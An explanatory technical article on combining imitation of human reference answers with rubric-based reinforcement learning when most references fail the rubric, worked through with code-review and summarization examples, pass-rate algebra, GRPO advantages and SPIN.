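# Training a language model on a rubric that most of its human reference data fails

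## Human references, rubrics and how they come to disagree

Developers usually use two steps to train a language model for a task such as summarizing articles or reviewing code. The model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. It then produces its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The two steps conflict when the scoring system would fail most of the human answers, because the second step then makes less likely the kind of text that the first step taught the model to produce. Summarization and code review are clear examples, because people wrote most of the human answers for some other purpose.

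### The two training steps

Before either step, the model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then collect tasks, each with a human-written answer, the *human reference*. Supervised fine-tuning, or *imitation* for short, raises the probability that the model gives to each reference, token by token. For a task x and a reference with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it maximizes

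log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

No term in this sum measures quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective therefore doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a slightly different synonym, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every human example, including the bad ones. If thirty of a hundred near-identical code changes carry the comment "why do we need this", the model that fits the data best will write that comment about 30% of the time.

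The second step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the *policy*, is a probability distribution over possible answers. It samples some answers to a task, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an update shifts probability toward the answers with higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that imitation works one token at a time toward a specific answer, while reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also shows the model which responses to avoid.

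Stiennon and colleagues took their reward from a reward model, a second network that they trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Such a network is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, so they subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, π₀ is the *starting model* for reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The imitation step produced the starting model, so the human references keep some influence during the second step through the penalty, which keeps the policy close to that model.

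### Turning a rubric into a number

A *rubric* is a list of stated criteria for an answer. According to Lambert, rubrics spread through model training in late 2024 and 2025 as a way to extend reinforcement learning from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to tasks without them. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric has ten criteria, and the first is that the answer includes exactly five artifacts.

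Code review is a smaller example. When a developer proposes a change to a program, colleagues comment on it before it becomes part of the product. Suppose the change makes an automated test pause for five seconds before reading from a database, and a colleague writes, "why do we need this". A code review dataset stores the changed lines as the task and the colleague's comment as the human reference. *DeepCRCEval* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists this exact comment among those unsuitable for a model. Between people, the question starts a discussion, but a model in the usual set-up comments only once, so the developer has nobody to reply to.

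Three of the nine criteria that Lu and colleagues drew up will do for a rubric: the comment names the problem, gives the reason it matters, and proposes a fix. A comment that passes might run:

> This pause hides a timing bug. The test can read the table before the background writer has saved its row. On a slow machine five seconds may be too short, and the test will then fail at random. It would be better to wait for the writer's "finished" signal.

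A *judge*, either a person or a model, decides yes or no on each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns these verdicts into a *rubric reward* by adding the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and dividing by the sum of all the weights, so that scores are comparable between long and short rubrics. The paper gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If the problem is essential, the reason important and the fix optional, the weights sum to 2.0.

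| Comment | Problem (1.0) | Reason (0.7) | Fix (0.3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "why do we need this" | no | no | no | 0 |
| "remove this line" | no | no | yes | 0.15 |
| "The test can read the table before the writer has saved its row." | yes | no | no | 0.5 |
| "Tests that sleep fail at random on slow machines. Wait for a signal." | no | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| The full comment above | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

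The two middling comments tie, although a developer might find one far more useful than the other. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summing points because different patterns of met criteria can earn the same reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the rule for combining verdicts is a separate design choice from the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the main weakness of rubric rewards lies in how the criteria are recombined rather than in the criteria themselves.

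Small differences in scoring conventions can change a human reference's score a lot. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses points from −10 to +10, with negative points for faults. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds up the judge's points, divides them by the total positive points available, and clips each answer's score to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives a comment 5 points for the problem, 3 for the reason and 2 for the fix, and takes off 4 if the comment is so general that it would fit any change. "Why do we need this" then scores −4/10, or −0.4, which is clipped to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) clips only the average over all conversations, so the −0.4 would lower that average. If the other comment in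 the set is the full one, which scores 1, the first method gives a mean of 0.5 and the second 0.3.

Gunjal et al. instead phrase faults positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", with a weight of 0.9. The colleague's remark meets that criterion because it is a bare question and contains no misinformation. Adding the criterion to the three-part rubric would raise the remark's score from 0 to 0.9/2.9, or 0.31.

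The *pass rate* is the share of answers that meet the rubric, or a stated threshold on it. It depends on all of these choices and on where the criteria came from. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each task from that task's reference answer, and a reference should seldom fail a rubric built from it. Lu and colleagues based their criteria on earlier research and interviews with seven developers. Because those criteria were not drawn from what any particular reviewer had written, many of the references can fail them.

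Older scoring methods could not produce this conflict. They were *reference-based metrics*, which measure a candidate text's similarity to the human reference, so the reference itself gets full marks by definition. BLEU counts how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference, and ROUGE counts how many of the reference's word sequences occur in the candidate. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Text Summarization* that ROUGE requires exact matches, so a synonym gets no credit.

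If we compare single words and use the colleague's remark as the reference, the full comment above shares one of the remark's five words ("this") and scores 0.2. The comment "Why is this needed" shares two and scores 0.4. Lu and colleagues found a comment generator that produced those same four words about a program with a deadlock, a fault in which two processes wait for each other forever.

### References as by-products

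The colleague who typed "why do we need this" was not trying to write a model answer. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) tracked the questions reviewers asked themselves and others during a review. It found that they mostly ask "why" and "what" questions early on, while they are still getting oriented, and ask whether the code works later. Comments phrased as questions can also serve different purposes. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) classes "Why is this needed?" as a request for clarification but "wrong indent?" as a suggestion.

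Much of the value can also come later in the conversation. *Explaining Explanations* (Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a thread from the Chromium browser project in which a reviewer writes "Let's remove this", the code's author asks why, the reviewer points to a similar case, and the author makes the change. The first comment contains the fix, but the reason appears only in the reviewer's reply.

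The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the publishers ran beside them. Researchers first used it for question answering, as *Newsroom* (2018) recounts, and later joined the bullets end to end and treated the result as a summary. Joining the bullets affects the coherence of the references, according to the *Survey on Abstractive Text Summarization* (2024). Automatic collection can also leave unrelated text in the references. Kryściński and colleagues show a reference about a footballer that ends with a link to a story about the team's Christmas party.

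Reddit users often end a long post with a summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018) quotes one forum's rule that every post must end with one. Some of these summaries therefore exist because a moderator would otherwise delete the post. *MentSum* (2022), a dataset from mental health forums, warns that the poster's emotional state may affect how fluent and complete the summary is.

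References can also fail a rubric because they were written for a different purpose. Posters write for people who have the post on the screen, but Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how well it conveys the post to someone who can't read it. One of their examples comes from a 20-year-old man who had had a girlfriend for three years but had never been on a date. His TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", and someone who read only the TL;DR would probably assume a breakup.

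### Three explanations for a low human score

The simplest explanation is that the dataset holds poor samples of human work. The colleague could have written the full comment if someone had asked for it, but the researchers collected a passing remark instead. A low score is then weak evidence of what people can do, because it depends largely on how the data was gathered.

Alternatively, the rubric may set a higher standard than people normally meet. Widyasari and colleagues labeled 793 review comments from Google projects, where the official guide tells reviewers to explain themselves, and kept only comments that a filter had marked as useful. Even so, 42% proposed a change without a reason, and 38% gave both a change and a reason. Most of these comments, though reasonably good samples of ordinary work, would fail a rubric that requires a reason and a fix.

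People can disagree about how strict a rubric should be. *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) derived its criteria from 103 survey responses. A comment needs a clear intention and a reason, while a suggested next step is optional. A bare "Why?" is insufficient. In samples from the same source dataset, 71.2% of comments met these criteria, while 8% met the combined tests of Lu and colleagues. Both groups studied developers' opinions, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rubric behind it.

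The third explanation is that the measurement is at fault. The rubric may have no criterion for what makes the human answer good, such as tact or a question that leads the author to find the bug. The judge may also lack the context that made the answer good, such as the rest of the file, an earlier comment, or a project convention.

The judging procedure can also add bias. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) had their judge model write its own ideal comment first and let it use that comment as a reference when scoring the human one. They did this because the judge had been giving nearly everything a 9 or 10. But a reviewer who raised a different and equally real problem could look poor by comparison. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, and their agreement with the judge ranged from 0.64 for clarity to 0.85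 for relevance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement on how to apply the criteria, but it doesn't show whether the criteria left something out.

Summaries have the same problem, because people disagree about what is important. Kryściński and colleagues asked annotators to mark the sentences they had based their summaries on in 100 news articles, which averaged about 17 sentences each. On average, at least three of five annotators agreed on only 0.63 sentences per article. The figure rose to 1.39 when the annotators had three set questions to answer. A rubric that lists particular facts may therefore fail a decent summary written with a different reader in mind.

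All three explanations can hold within one dataset. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) sorted 184 comments they considered unsuitable as training targets. Of these, 25 were unclear, which fits the first explanation, and 61 depended on information outside the displayed lines, which fits the third. The other 98 proposed no change, and 56 of those were plain questions like the one in the running example. Such a question can be a good answer that the rubric overlooks if the task is to take part in a discussion, but a poor sample if the task is to leave one comment that has to stand alone.

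The explanations do make different predictions.

| If the cause is … | People who write new answers for the purpose | Readers who compare answers without the rubric | A judge who receives the full file and thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor samples | mostly pass | prefer answers that pass | still fails the old references |
| A bar above normal practice | mostly fail | prefer answers that pass, if the bar tracks quality | still fails the old references |
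| A rubric that omits a real merit | may fail despite good work | often prefer the human references | still fails the old references |
| A judge without the context | pass, if they see only what the judge sees | prefer the human references once they know the context | passes more of the old references |

Each test has a weakness. Writers who have seen the rubric show what people can do when instructed, but not what they would write by their own idea of a good answer. Readers tend to favor longer answers. In the Reddit experiments, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the larger model trained on human feedback and its imitation-only counterpart. For code review, one can also check whether the developer changed the code afterwards, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the comment. If "why do we need this" led the developer to remove the five-second pause and fix the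 timing bug, the comment was useful even though its rubric reward was zero.

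## What the mathematics says about combining imitation with a rubric reward

Some short algebra shows where a model trained with both imitation and the rubric reward ends up, whatever the reason for the low human scores. The result depends mostly on the pass rate of the human references and the model's own pass rate before training on them. For simplicity, this section gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes the rubric and 0 if it fails, except where a graded score matters.

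### Imitation as a reward for copying

Both training steps adjust the model by following a gradient (written ∇), the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. In reinforcement learning the quantity is the average reward. For a task x its gradient, the *policy gradient*, is

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and training estimates it from the few that the model samples.

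For imitation, the gradient for a human reference y* is just ∇log π(y* | x), with no sampling and no reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote it in the same form:

∇log π(y* | x) = Σ π(y | x) · 1[y = y*] · (1 / π(y | x)) · ∇log π(y | x)

The indicator 1[y = y*] equals 1 if y matches the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. Only the y = y* term of the sum is nonzero, and in that term π and 1/π cancel, which leaves the left-hand side. Imitation is therefore a policy gradient in which an exact copy of the human answer gets a reward of 1, everything else gets 0, and each sampled answer is weighted by one over its probability. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity in *GFT*. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes imitation as treating every reference as better than average by the same fixed amount.

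This expression does not include the rubric. The reviewer's "why do we need this" gets a reward of 1 under imitation, even though it scores 0 on the three-part rubric. The full comment about the timing bug scores 1 on the rubric but gets 0 under imitation because nobody wrote it in those words.

If the model would produce a reference once in a million tries, the weight 1/π is a million, which exactly offsets how rarely the model would sample it. So imitation doesn't weaken on references that the model is unlikely to produce. Wu and Gan both consider this a defect that makes training unstable. Wu's remedy multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, which cancels the weight. Training on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0% with plain imitation and to 31.6% with Wu's remedy.

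The same remedy is risky when the references fail the rubric, because it favors references to which the model already assigns high probability, whatever their quality. It could easily favor a stock remark such as "why do we need this", and it would give less weight to an unusual and excellent comment.

Some researchers question how much the identity explains. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) cautions that two methods can share a gradient at each step without having the same objective. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual complaints about imitation come from poor data design. They trained models on a box-pushing puzzle and a card arithmetic game. Plain imitation performed very badly when the instructions changed, but training on varied prompts fixed that, and including worked reasoning helped on harder versions. With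 both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, their demonstrations were all correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about references that fail. If anything, the results fit the identity, since choosing the data is a way to choose which answers receive the 1.

### Training on both signals at once

Some methods, including *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *UFT*, merge the two steps. The simplest way to merge them is to maximize the pass rate p minus λ times the cross-entropy to the human data. Cross-entropy is the average of −log π(y* | x), which imitation minimizes, and λ sets how much imitation counts.

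Let p₀ be the share of human references that pass. A policy is then a choice of how often to pass, plus a choice of which answers to give within the passing group and the failing group. The second choice doesn't affect the pass rate, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the answers within each group occur in the same proportions as in the human data. That leaves only p to choose. Apart from a constant, the objective is

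J(p) = p + λ [p₀ ln p + (1 − p₀) ln(1 − p)]

At the maximum the slope is zero:

1 + λp₀/p − λ(1 − p₀)/(1 − p) = 0

Multiplying by p(1 − p) and collecting terms gives

p² − (1 − λ)p − λp₀ = 0

Suppose one reference in ten passes, so p₀ = 0.1. At λ = 1 the model's optimal pass rate is √0.1, or about 0.32, which is three times the references' rate but still means failing two times out of three. At λ = 0.1 it passes 91% of the time. For small λ the failure rate is roughly λ(1 − p₀), so getting failures down to 1% requires a λ of about 0.01. No positive λ gets them to zero, because a model that never wrote "why do we need this" would give zero probability to text in the data, and its cross-entropy would be infinite.

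As long as some references pass, the ideal solution under this pass/fail reward gives the same passing answers as the human data, only more often. A graded rubric that gives extra reward for going beyond those answers could introduce new kinds of good answer.

Even when no reference passes (p₀ = 0), the best pass rate is 1 − λ for λ below 1, or 90% at λ = 0.1. Cross-entropy penalizes the model for making human answers rare, but adds no separate penalty for answers that no human gave. The model would have to find those answers by sampling, and the formula assumes that it does.

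The effect of a given λ also depends on whether the imitation loss is measured per answer or per token, so two developers who both report "equal weights" may be running very different experiments. The cross-entropy above is per answer, whereas *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* writes the standard imitation loss as an average over tokens. If every reference has 50 tokens, a λ of 1 on that average is equivalent to a λ of 0.02 per answer, and the best pass rate is 98%.

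### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

In the more common sequence, imitation produces the starting model, and reinforcement learning then maximizes the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence from that model. Here p₀ is the starting model's pass rate, which equals the references' pass rate only if the model imitates them perfectly.

The derivation is much the same. For a given pass rate, the KL divergence is smallest when the proportions within the passing and failing groups stay as they were, which gives

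KL = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)]

Setting the slope of p − β·KL to zero yields

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + 1/β

or, solved for p,

p = p₀·e^(1/β) / (p₀·e^(1/β) + 1 − p₀)

Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). A starting model with p₀ = 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 7.4, which raises the pass rate from 10% to 45%. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is 148, which raises it to 94%.

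The table compares the two arrangements. In the joint columns p₀ refers to the references, and in the penalty columns to the starting model.

| p₀ | Joint, λ = 1 | Joint, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.5 | Penalty, β = 0.2 | KL cost of always passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1/512 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 6.2 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 2.3 nats |
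| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.2 nats |

The last column is the KL divergence at p = 1, where the formula reduces to ln(1/p₀). This is the smallest divergence from the starting model that a policy can have if its answers always pass. Sampling from the starting model until an answer passes achieves exactly this minimum and takes 1/p₀ tries on average.

The more criteria a rubric has, the further a model must diverge from its starting distribution to always pass. If a rubric has nine independent criteria and the starting model meets each one half the time, it meets all nine in one answer out of 512, and always passing requires a KL divergence from the starting model of 9 × ln 2, or 6.2 nats. Real criteria overlap, since a comment that gives a reason usually names the problem as well. In the code review sample where 8% of comments met the combined tests of Lu and colleagues, a model that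 copied those comments perfectly would need to diverge by 2.5 nats to always pass.

The penalty adds up over the whole answer, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. An implementation that instead averages it over tokens applies a much weaker penalty at the same β.

If the starting model never produces a passing answer, the penalty for moving to passing answers is infinite and the pass rate stays at zero. Mroueh (2025) proves a version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores answers relative to one another. A pass rate that starts strictly between 0 and 1 settles at a higher value, but one that starts at 0 stays there. Mroueh also trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test questions rose from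 21% to 37.5%, but hardly changed on questions where it started at zero.

That is a much smaller gain than the penalty allows. For a question that starts at 21%, the formula gives more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. The formula is best read as an upper limit, and a short training run can stop far below it. Questions that start at zero lower the average further.

### What imitation does to the starting point

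p₀ is the starting model's pass rate, so imitation's effect on p₀ matters more than the human score alone. Suppose a model passes 30% of the time before imitation and 10% afterwards. The KL divergence from the starting model needed to always pass rises from 1.2 to 2.3 nats, and the best pass rate at β = 0.5 falls from 76% to 45%. Such a drop is plausible, since imitation has made some code review models worse.

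But if a model starts with a pass rate of 1 in 512 and the references pass 10% of the time, imitating them is a large improvement. It also makes the rubric reward more useful. If answers are sampled in groups of eight and graded pass/fail, the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight fail. A model with a 10% pass rate produces at least one passing answer for 57% of tasks, while a model at 1 in 512 does so for under 2%. A developer should therefore compare the references' pass rate with the model's pass rate before imitation.

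Reinforcement learning in turn undoes part of the imitation. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, assume a starting model that matches the human data exactly and work out how much its cross-entropy to that data rises in the second step. For a pass/fail reward their formula becomes

C = ln(1 − p₀ + p₀·e^(1/β)) − p₀/β

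The rise is 0.29 nats at β = 0.5 and 2.26 nats at β = 0.2 when p₀ = 0.1. It is zero if all the human answers to a task earn the same reward.

Their experiment doesn't support the theorem as well as they suggest. They trained a small Qwen model to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The imitation loss jumped when reinforcement learning began and ended higher than the untrained model's. But the references in this task are the correct labels, so they all earn the full reward, and the theorem, taken exactly, predicts no rise. Something outside the theorem must have caused the rise, perhaps an imperfect fit to the data or a change in output format.

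When the order was reversed, with imitation after reinforcement learning, accuracy ended at 67.2%, below the untrained model's 69.5%. The loss could be far larger when most references fail the rubric. If only 10% of them pass, imitation that runs to completion brings any model's pass rate to 10%.

### A human answer in a scored group

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same task and gives each one an *advantage*:

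advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Several recent methods add an outside answer to the group so the model has something to learn from when its own attempts fail. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) uses solutions from a stronger reasoning model and explicitly assumes that they earn high rewards. Gan and colleagues use groups of eight, with one expert solution, three from a larger model and four from the model being trained.

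If the outside answer is a human reference that scores below the model's own answers on a graded rubric, reinforcement learning pushes down the same text that imitation pushes up. For example, if seven model answers score 0.6 and the human reference scores 0.2, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.132. The human reference then has an advantage of −0.35/0.132, or −2.65, and each model answer has an advantage of +0.38.

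How far the human answer falls short makes no difference here. When seven answers tie and one is lower, the lower one's advantage is always −√7, so a human score of 0.59 would also give −2.65. *MAG* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The same two human scores would then have advantages of −0.35 and about −0.01, which seems to better reflect how bad they are.

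In Mroueh's analysis, the division also changes the effect of the KL penalty, replacing the exponent 1/β with 1/(βs), where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. With p₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this raises the best pass rate after the first round from 45% to 99%. Reusing a β from one algorithm in another therefore requires checking how each normalizes the reward.

The sign of the advantage depends on the other answers in the group. Early in training, the model's seven answers might all score 0, and then a human answer that scores 0.2 has an advantage of +2.65. That advantage becomes negative once the model's answers score higher than the human one, so a weak reference can help at first but hinder training later.

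How strongly the push acts on the human text also depends on how a probability ratio is calculated. GRPO multiplies each advantage by the policy's current probability for a token divided by the token's probability under the process that produced it. When a human reviewer wrote the token, that second probability is unknown. *MOER* (2026) follows a common practice and sets it to 1. The ratio is then the policy's own probability, so reinforcement learning has little effect on human phrasings that the model seldom uses, while imitation, which has no such factor, can keep making them more likely. *MAG* instead divides by the policy's probability at the start of the round, so the ratio begins at 1 and the push affects rare phrasings too.

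Weighting the references by the model's success rate can go wrong for the same reason. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) sample two answers per question, estimate the model's pass rate p from them, and multiply the imitation loss by 1 − p. This weight equals the reference's advantage over the model if the reference passes, and they had cleaned their data to make sure it did. If the reference fails, its advantage is −p. For a model that passes 60% of the time, the method would then apply a weight of +0.4 where the advantage is −0.6. On tasks where the model always fails, the method would imitate the failing reference with a weight of 1.

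A simple safeguard is to ignore negative advantages on outside text. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for answers that the model produces with expert help, counting only how far they exceed the average of the model's own attempts. Applied to human references, the rule would use a weak reference while it still beats that average and drop it afterwards. For data of unknown quality, this looks like a better default than either extreme.

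### Preference pairs that always favor the human

Preference optimization trains on pairs of answers, and someone has to decide which answer in each pair is better. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, settles this by rule. The dataset answer y always wins against the model's own answer y′. Each round minimizes

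log(1 + e^(−d)), with d = α log[π(y)/πₜ(y)] − α log[π(y′)/πₜ(y′)]

where πₜ is the model from the previous round and α controls the step size. The loss falls as the dataset answer gains probability relative to the model's. Then the new model writes a fresh set of losing answers and the process repeats.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process comes to rest only when the model's distribution equals that of the data. Their formula for one ideal round is

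πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ · (data/πₜ)^(1/α)

For example, suppose α = 2, the model passes half the time, and the references pass 10% of the time. If the model already matches the reference data within both the passing and failing groups, each round moves its log-odds of passing halfway to those of the references. The pass rate falls from 50% to 25%, then 16%, then 13%, even though the method is working as designed.

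With SPIN, Chen and colleagues raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. But the "human" side of their pairs came from conversations that OpenAI's models had generated, and SPIN helped because this data was better than the model. Chen and colleagues had noticed this lasting gap in quality, and they acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits what the model can reach. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, also describes the outcome as a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

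Even with good references, the rule penalizes good answers that differ from them. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) gives the example of two correct spreadsheet formulas, SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. Plain SPIN penalizes whichever one isn't the reference, and the two can swap roles from one training example to the next. Xie's method avoids much of this by running the formulas. A formula that gives a wrong result gets full weight as the losing answer, a correct but different one gets at most a quarter of that weight, and one that won't run gets none. This raised the share of correct results by 6 percentage points over imitation, to 87.1%.

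A rubric could do the same job for comments and summaries. Xie only reduces weights, because the reference formulas are correct. When most references fail the rubric, though, a pair in which the model's answer passes and the human's fails should be reversed, or at least left out.

SPIN also has trouble when the model gets close to matching the reference answers. If the model's answer is identical to the reference, d is always zero and the pair provides no training signal. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) traces unstable training to this case, and *SPACE* (2025) found that SPIN and two similar methods peaked and then got worse.

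### Ways out and what each gives up

The most direct fix is to filter the references and imitate only those that pass. In the identity above, an exact copy then earns 1 only if the copied answer meets the rubric. But with a pass rate of 10%, filtering discards nine references in ten, and the tasks that remain may be the easy ones, where even a hurried reviewer wrote something complete.

Even a fairly accurate judge can leave many bad references in the filtered set. Suppose 10 of 100 references are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It keeps 9 good references and 9 bad ones, so half of the filtered set still fails.

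Lin and colleagues instead sampled 16 answers per question from a model already trained on the task and kept the correct ones. This provides plenty of data, but it is no longer human-written and includes any errors the checker misses.

Conditioning on the score keeps every reference. The developer adds the rubric result to each task, so that the model learns what failing and passing comments look like, and then always asks for a passing one. If the model learns this perfectly, its answers follow the distribution of the passing human answers. Penalized reinforcement learning reaches the same distribution as β approaches zero, if it starts from a perfect copy of the human data.

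The weakness is that only the passing tenth of the data shows the model what to write when asked for a passing answer. The model may also learn a feature that merely accompanies high scores, such as length. If no reference passes, the model has no examples of a passing answer to learn from.

A short warm start uses imitation just long enough to teach the format and the basics of the task. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes imitation as essential when the model doesn't know the task or rarely produces a good answer. But *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that after too much imitation, reinforcement learning could not restore the lost performance on unfamiliar problems.

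Imitation can do this kind of damage even when the references are correct. Gan and colleagues found that imitation followed by GRPO did worse on mathematics than GRPO alone, although imitation by itself had improved the same model on several benchmarks. They used no KL penalty, so the result can't be due to a penalty for moving away from the imitated model. They think imitation narrowed the range of answers the model would try. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* reports a related trade-off in models that read images. Imitation improved their performance on hard questions but made their answers wordier and worsened their performance on easy questions.

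So a warm start gives up some of the information in the references and adds a stopping point the developer must choose. The imitation loss is a poor guide to that choice because it keeps falling as the model gets better at copying failures. The pass rate on held-out tasks and the share of tasks where at least one of several samples passes are more useful. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues for designing the imitation stage around the stage that follows it.

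Finally, the developer can drop imitation. Wen and colleagues found that models scored higher on a mathematics benchmark after GRPO alone than after imitation. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% before training, 52.2% after imitating a larger model's cleaned-up solutions, and 59.4% after GRPO alone. A 0.6-billion-parameter model went from 22.0% to 24.2% with imitation and to 36.2% with GRPO. However, the questions had checkable answers, and both models could already solve them sometimes.

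Without imitation, the model learns nothing from a task it never passes unless the rubric gives partial credit. The rubric must also cover everything the developer wants. If it omits tact or a particular project's conventions, the model could have learned them in training only from the references. Training also no longer limits the harm from a faulty rubric by keeping the model close to human work, because any KL penalty now keeps the policy near the model as it was before it saw the references.

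## Arguments for and against aiming above the human data

How much a developer should worry about losing the human references depends on how far above them the rubric aims. "Superhuman" can mean better than the average answer in the dataset, better than a skilled person who has time to do the job properly, or better than people can judge.

A model that writes the full comment about the timing bug where the dataset has "why do we need this" has done better than the dataset, but an experienced reviewer with half an hour to spare could have written the same comment. To do better than that reviewer, the model would have to find faults that the reviewer overlooks but can confirm once someone points them out. No rubric lets people reliably score comments they can't check, such as a prediction that a design will cause trouble after five more years of changes.

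A low pass rate on its own shows only that the rubric sets a standard above the dataset average. It may not mean that any single requirement is hard. If people meet each of nine independent criteria 80% of the time, only 13% of their answers meet all nine, and with twenty such criteria the figure is about 1%. If the criteria are not independent, the individual rates say little about the overall pass rate. With nine criteria at 80% each, it could be anywhere from zero, if every answer misses at least one criterion, to 80%, if the same fifth of the answers fails all nine.

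People can meet each criterion in a rubric like this, but most of the human reference data doesn't meet all of them at once. Someone who has the list can go down it and add what is missing, so the rubric mostly measures thoroughness. The exception is when meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet, as when a comment must give a problem, a reason and a fix in under thirty words.

### Judging an answer is easier than writing one

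The most common argument for a higher target is that people can recognize better answers than they can write. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, gives an early version of this argument. Many of the team at first preferred human-written examples to ratings, because an example carries more information. They came to think that the best annotators' writing ability limited what a model could learn by imitation, but that annotators could still usefully compare two answers better than their own. They likened this to art, which people can criticize even if they can't make it.

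The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A machine whose abilities differ from a person's may copy the wrong part of what the person does. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. The robot imitates the person best by failing every time, which matches the person's behavior in 5% of trials. Succeeding slowly never matches it, because the person never stacks slowly. KL divergence from the person also favors constant failure, at ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, compared with infinity for slow success.

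In code review also, a model that comments only once can copy a reviewer's "why do we need this" but not the discussion that follows. A useful substitute for that discussion is a long comment that stands alone, which reviewers rarely write.

Christiano's fallback is to maximize a score instead. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after long deliberation, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can be more capable than the person who would otherwise do the work. They could have hours for each decision, assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, and they could rate small steps as well as finished results.

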